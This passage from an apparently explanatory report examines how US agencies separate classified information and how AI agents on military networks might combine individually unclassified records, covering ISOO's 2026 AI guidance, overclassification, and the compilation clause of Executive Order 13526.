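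These accounts suggest that the department separates levels mainly by using separate installations. An agent on GenAI.mil should be unable to search a Secret store because the store is on a different network. None of the accounts describes how the department separates records within one classified network, where two analysts cleared to the same level may have different categories. Fortune (2026) reports the fear that intelligence agencies' need-to-know rules would collapse if every analyst's assistant had access to all of an agency's secrets. Separate networks don't prevent that, so an agency would also need either category checks on each record or a different assistant for each compartment.

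It is also unclear how much data the military's assistants can reach. An official told Vincent that it was impossible to build agents on GenAI.mil or to connect it to an inbox, but the department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents there by May. The official and the department may define "agent" differently. Failures on the classified networks would probably be classified too, so the lack of public reports is even weaker evidence that none have occurred than it is for Copilot.

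The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) sets standards for handling classified information across the US government. Its March 2026 guidance on AI forbids agency staff to enter classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not accredited for such information (ISOO, 2026). The rule governs which systems may hold classified information, and agencies decide what an agent on an approved system may combine or pass on.

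The labels on these networks may be wrong to begin with. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying documents because, he wrote, outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* adds that an Air Force notice had reported high error rates and frequent overclassification. If records are overclassified, an agent that enforces their labels correctly will hide records its users need, and its context label will rise faster than it should.

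### Unclassified items that are secret together

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs classification in the United States, and ISOO (2026) was still applying it in an August 2026 notice about appeals. Under a provision close to the join rule, anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. To limit label creep, the order also requires authors to mark which portions of a document are classified. Where only a small part is, they should put it in a separate addendum if practicable, so that the rest can circulate more widely.

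Section 1.7(e) allows a compilation to have a higher label than the join of its items' labels. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that no single item already reveals.

If the port timetable, the fuel order and the leave list were unclassified American records, the join of their labels would be Unclassified. Under the order, an authorised official could still classify the three together as Secret, but would have to determine that disclosing the sailing date could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and be able to describe that damage. The date would also have to fall under a listed subject, such as military plans. The order forbids classification in cases of significant doubt.

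An institution can do this to label a fact that the labels on its records don't protect, but the procedure depends on a person noticing the connection. An employee without classification authority who writes something that seems to need classifying must protect the text and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Software could likewise hold back an agent's answer until the agency decides. But the frigate would have been at sea for weeks by then, and an agent that combines records all day could produce more such cases than officials can review. Agencies could list known combinations in the classification guides that the order requires them to write, and software could check answers against those lists. ISOO's March notice on AI doesn't mention compilations.

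The clause also protects only the compilation. The timetable, the fuel order and the leave list would each remain unclassified, so another agent with access to all three could reach the same conclusion. To prevent that, the agency would have to classify at least one of the records, which it could do only if that record met the standard by itself.
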